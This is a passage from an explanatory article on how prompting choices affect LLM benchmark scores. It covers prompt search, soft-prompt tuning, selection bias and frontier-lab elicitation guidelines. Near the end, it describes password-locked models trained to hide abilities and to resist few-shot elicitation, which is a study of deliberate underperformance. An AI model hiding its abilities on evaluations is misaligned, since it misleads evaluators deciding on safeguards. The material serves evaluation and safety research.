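| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

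With each model's best prompting method, scores were an average of 6 points higher than with HELM's prompt. The gain was 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B and 2.3 for o3-mini. The gap between the top and bottom models shrank from 23 points to 13.

### Rankings changed on single benchmarks but not overall

The paper emphasises that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. But the six models rank in the same order in all five columns above, so someone choosing a model by its average score would have made the same choice with any of these methods.

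Rankings also change on the same five benchmarks if every model gets the plain reasoning prompt, so the changes don't depend on finding a separate prompt for each model. Rankings change on five of the seven benchmarks, though not the same five, with DSPy's layout, HELM's instruction and no reasoning. This is partly because some models were almost tied. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best prompts. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so neither lead is reliable.

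Some changes are much too large to be due to chance. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B rose from last place to second as its accuracy went from 80.2% to 91.9%. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on GPQA rose from 40.4% to 55.8% when only the layout changed. Gemini lost almost 7 points on GSM8K from the same change. These gains and losses largely cancelled out, so the new layout raised the average by less than a point.

### What asking for reasoning did

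Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason. The average score across all models and benchmarks was 61.4% with DSPy's layout alone, 66.2% with reasoning and 66.3% with the two search methods.

On MedCalc-Bench, changing the prompt affected one model's score much more than another's. With HELM's prompt, o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 21.0%. When the prompt asked for reasoning, o3-mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before answering, so the request hardly changed its score, while Claude usually had to be asked. The 13-point gap was real for anyone using HELM's prompt, but it didn't show that Claude was worse at medical calculations. Even the higher scores may be below the models' best, because Aali and colleagues limited replies to fewer than 200 tokens.

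They also conclude that reasoning makes models less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. They tested this on MedCalc-Bench by comparing three prompts that asked for reasoning with three matching prompts that didn't.

| Model | Without reasoning | Standard deviation | With reasoning | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.7% | 3.5 points | 21.7% | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4o | 19.9% | 1.0 point | 26.8% | 0.2 points |

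Accuracy clearly rose, but the fall in sensitivity is less certain because three prompts give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation and the test covers two models on one benchmark. Still, it is plausible that once a model works through a calculation, its answer depends more on those steps than on how the question was phrased.

A search can still help on other kinds of task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with DSPy's layout, 75.3% with reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2. The paper notes that the last score approaches those of much larger models on HELM's public leaderboard, such as GPT-4o's 81.7%. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4o didn't get an optimised prompt.

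The searches cost less than $10 each, but the prompts produced by BFRS and MIPROv2 added over 1,700 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for the plain reasoning prompt. These counts exclude the tokens the model writes while reasoning.

### Training a prompt that isn't made of words

Asking for reasoning does little for a base model that can't keep to the required answer format. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching the model the format without changing its weights. Erkan gives the example of a benchmark that expects "#### Berlin" and marks "It is Berlin" as wrong.

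A language model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors placed in front of the question's own. They don't have to match any real words. In symbols, the model receives

*Z* = [*S*; *E*(*X*)],

where *E*(*X*) stands for the question's vectors and *S* for the soft prompt. Training adjusts only *S*, so that the model becomes more likely to give the reference answers to a set of training questions.

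Erkan and colleagues trained ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the vectors contain only about 42,000 numbers, and training took about a minute and a half. They kept the vectors and the training small so that training could teach the format but not the subject.

To check whether that worked, they measured format-following and knowledge separately on seven models and seven datasets. Format-following accuracy is the share of replies in the required form, whether or not they are right. Knowledge accuracy is the share of right answers, whatever their form. For multiple-choice questions, they measured knowledge by comparing the probabilities of the options. For open questions, a judge model checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reply.

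In a summary on Aleph Alpha's website, Erkan reports that format-following rose to 90–100% during training while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. The models took about 40 steps to learn multiple-choice formats and about 80 to learn open-ended ones. The tuned models also scored significantly higher than the same models with ordinary zero-shot or few-shot prompts. However, the few-shot prompts contained only three examples, while tuning used 640, so the two approaches differ in the number of examples as well as in method.

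The flat knowledge score is good evidence that most of the gain came from format, but the lenient marking weakens that evidence a little. In one of Erkan's examples, a base model correctly works out that a child has 16 seashells, then repeats the question and answers 8. A judge looking for the right answer anywhere in the reply would mark this correct. Rambling replies have more chances to include the right answer, so the knowledge scores before training may be too high, which could hide a small gain in knowledge.

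Aleph Alpha wants to use the method to choose between base models before fully instruction-tuning them. The researchers compared the ranking of the base models with that of their fully trained versions, and counted how many swaps of neighbouring models would turn one into the other. A ranking based on ordinary prompts needed about 11 swaps, while a random order would need 10.5 on average if the ranking included all seven models. Many of the untuned models scored close to zero, and the sorting program listed tied models alphabetically, so some of the apparent agreement in other rankings was due to alphabetical order. Rankings after soft-prompt tuning predicted the final order more reliably.

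Soft-prompt tuning requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It would suit the base Llama model from the Tabula-8B comparison, because that model's low scores probably came largely from unusable answers.

### The best of ten prompts looks too good

A search can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tests each one on its own set of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is

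√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

On average, the highest of ten such scores will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring prompt will therefore seem about 65% accurate, roughly 5 points too high, although it is no better than the other nine.

Testing all ten prompts on the same 200 questions usually reduces this error. Some questions are easy or hard regardless of the prompt. If the sample happens to contain many easy ones, all ten scores rise together, so no prompt gains an advantage.

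Suppose the model always gets 100 of the 200 questions right, always gets 60 wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 40. Its expected accuracy is still 60%, but only those 40 questions can separate the prompts. The part of the standard error that differs between prompts is then

√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 200 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points,

and the best of ten looks only about 2.4 points too good. The next table shows how the error grows with the number of prompts.

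| Prompts tried | Separate questions | Same questions, 40 of them uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points too high | 0.9 points too high |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.0 |

Testing two prompts on the same questions doesn't always make the comparison more accurate. In a stroke-prediction test, one prompt might push the model towards "yes" and the other towards "no". If the sample happens to include unusually few strokes, the second prompt's score rises and the first's falls, so using the same patients for both can make the gap between them look larger.

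To remove the error, a researcher can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. In the example, the chosen prompt would average 60% on 200 new questions, because its luck on the first set doesn't affect the second. The new score could still be a few points off, but it would be equally likely to be too high or too low. When the prompts differ in accuracy, luck may lead the researcher to choose one that isn't the best. The new score is then an unbiased estimate of the chosen prompt's accuracy, but it may understate the accuracy of the best of the ten.

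DSPy's searches follow this rule, but they sometimes compared prompts on very few questions. For MMLU-Pro they used only 35, and a score near 65% on that many questions has a standard error of about 8 points. This may be why MIPROv2 chose a prompt with which Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 68.5% using plain reasoning and 64.7% using HELM's prompt.

Aali and colleagues partly break the rule when they report each model's best score, because they use the test results to pick the best of the five methods. This barely affects the average gain, which is 6.1 points with each model's best method and would have been 6.0 with BFRS for every model.

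### How hard to try before concluding that an ability is absent

When evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. A developer who trusts the low score might release the model without safeguards, and a user might then find a better prompt. Evaluators therefore need a rule for how much effort to put into finding a good prompt.

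In its 2024 guidelines, METR recommends using two sets of tasks. Evaluators use the first, the dev set, to improve the prompts, tools and training and to check which failures remain. They stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five biggest if new types keep appearing. They then run the model on the second, the test set. A much higher score on the dev set than on the test set suggests that they have fitted their methods too closely to the dev set.

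METR's list of "spurious" failures includes cases where a model doesn't follow simple formatting instructions or is penalised for a reasonable interpretation of ambiguous ones. One sign of a spurious failure is that the same mistake recurs in the same direction, as it would if row numbers were always one too high. Evaluators may fix such failures even during the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success.

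A "real" failure has no obvious fix, and evaluators may try to fix it only on the dev set. The guidelines also describe "tradeoffs", where a change helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. One example is a model that does arithmetic without code when it could write code. If the model must do the arithmetic without code and gets it wrong, that is a real failure under the guidelines.

At the end, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to improve it. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete the process within a month. It warns that the result could be too low if evaluators count a fixable failure as a real one, or too high if they excuse a real one. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

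METR's example protocol adds a safety margin to a model's measured score because later methods may raise the score. For example, if a score of 50 would require stronger safeguards, a model that scores 42 would need them with a margin of 10 but not with a margin of 5. In a companion study, METR (2024) used agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how much further work might add.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers similar topics. Its checklist says researchers should set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of their development data and fix egregious failures. They should also try every prompting technique that could help, including step-by-step reasoning, and report attempts that didn't work. The institute bases how much effort it puts into elicitation on who might misuse the model, since an expert with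 a large budget could get more out of it than a beginner.

Developers' policies take a similar approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies, seven of which cover elicitation. Here are five of them, as they stood in December 2025.

| Developer | What the tests should aim for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The full ability that an adversary could extract, using the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses |
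| Google DeepMind | The abilities of systems that people are likely to build with the model |
| Microsoft | The model's full ability, with the resources that likely attackers would have |
| Meta | What a particular attacker could do with existing tools, possibly allowing for cost |
| Amazon | The outer limit of the model's critical abilities |

The same comparison quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies that sign it to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques". The Code mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and extra computing time. METR also quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which told researchers to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results with the resources of a realistic attacker. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

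None of these standards can prove that an ability is absent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities", but it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI applied that caution in August 2026, when it announced after a few days of testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the framework, a model with critical capabilities needs safeguards even during development.

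### Testing the methods on a known ability

Evaluators can't tell whether their methods have found all of an ordinary model's abilities. They can test those methods on password-locked models, such as Greenblatt and Roger's, because these models' hidden abilities are known in advance.

The number of good demonstrations that fine-tuning needed depended on the task. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, performance stayed below its known level no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of demonstrating them, could still recover most of the ability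 if the model's first attempts were reasonably good.

Solved examples in the prompt are a weaker tool than fine-tuning. For the multiple-choice task, the researchers trained the locked model to give poor answers even when the prompt contained a correct example. A low few-shot score therefore can't rule out an ability in a model that might be hiding it. Ordinary models don't have this training, so the result doesn't show that examples usually fail.

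These tests are also limited because the researchers created the hidden abilities by fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning may undo that more easily than it would fix a failure that arose naturally.

### Which score to use

A score from one fixed prompt estimates how well a model will do for people who send that prompt and accept the first reply. It takes few resources to produce and is easy to repeat, and developers can't raise it by searching longer for a better prompt. But it represents ordinary use only if people write prompts like that. HELM's usual prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, so its scores may be a poor estimate of how well a model does when someone asks it to show its working.

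The best score from a search estimates what someone could achieve with similar effort. It is more useful to a company that plans to build one system and test it carefully, and it is essential for judging what a determined attacker could do. It is a less reliable guide to what an employee would get from a quick question.

In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) suggest a compromise in which every model gets the same search method instead of the same prompt. They would ask which model is better at GSM8K with a stated program and method of optimising it, rather than which is better at GSM8K in general. Anyone could then repeat the comparison, but it could still favour models that respond well to that kind of search, just as a fixed prompt can favour models that suit its wording.

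Any search also needs a limit on how much help the prompt may give. Greenblatt and Roger count an ability as the model's own only if it appears with a "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability. A prompt may tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. With the patient table, a prompt could fairly explain that rows are numbered from 0, not counting the header. It couldn't fairly list the patients who hadn't had a stroke, because identifying them is part of the task.

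Aali and colleagues recommend that leaderboards report results from several prompts, so that readers can see how much a ranking depends on the prompt. They warn that their findings could encourage developers to game leaderboards by optimising prompts, unless the leaderboards standardise the types of prompt allowed, disclose how much prompt searching each entry involved, or summarise scores across several prompts.
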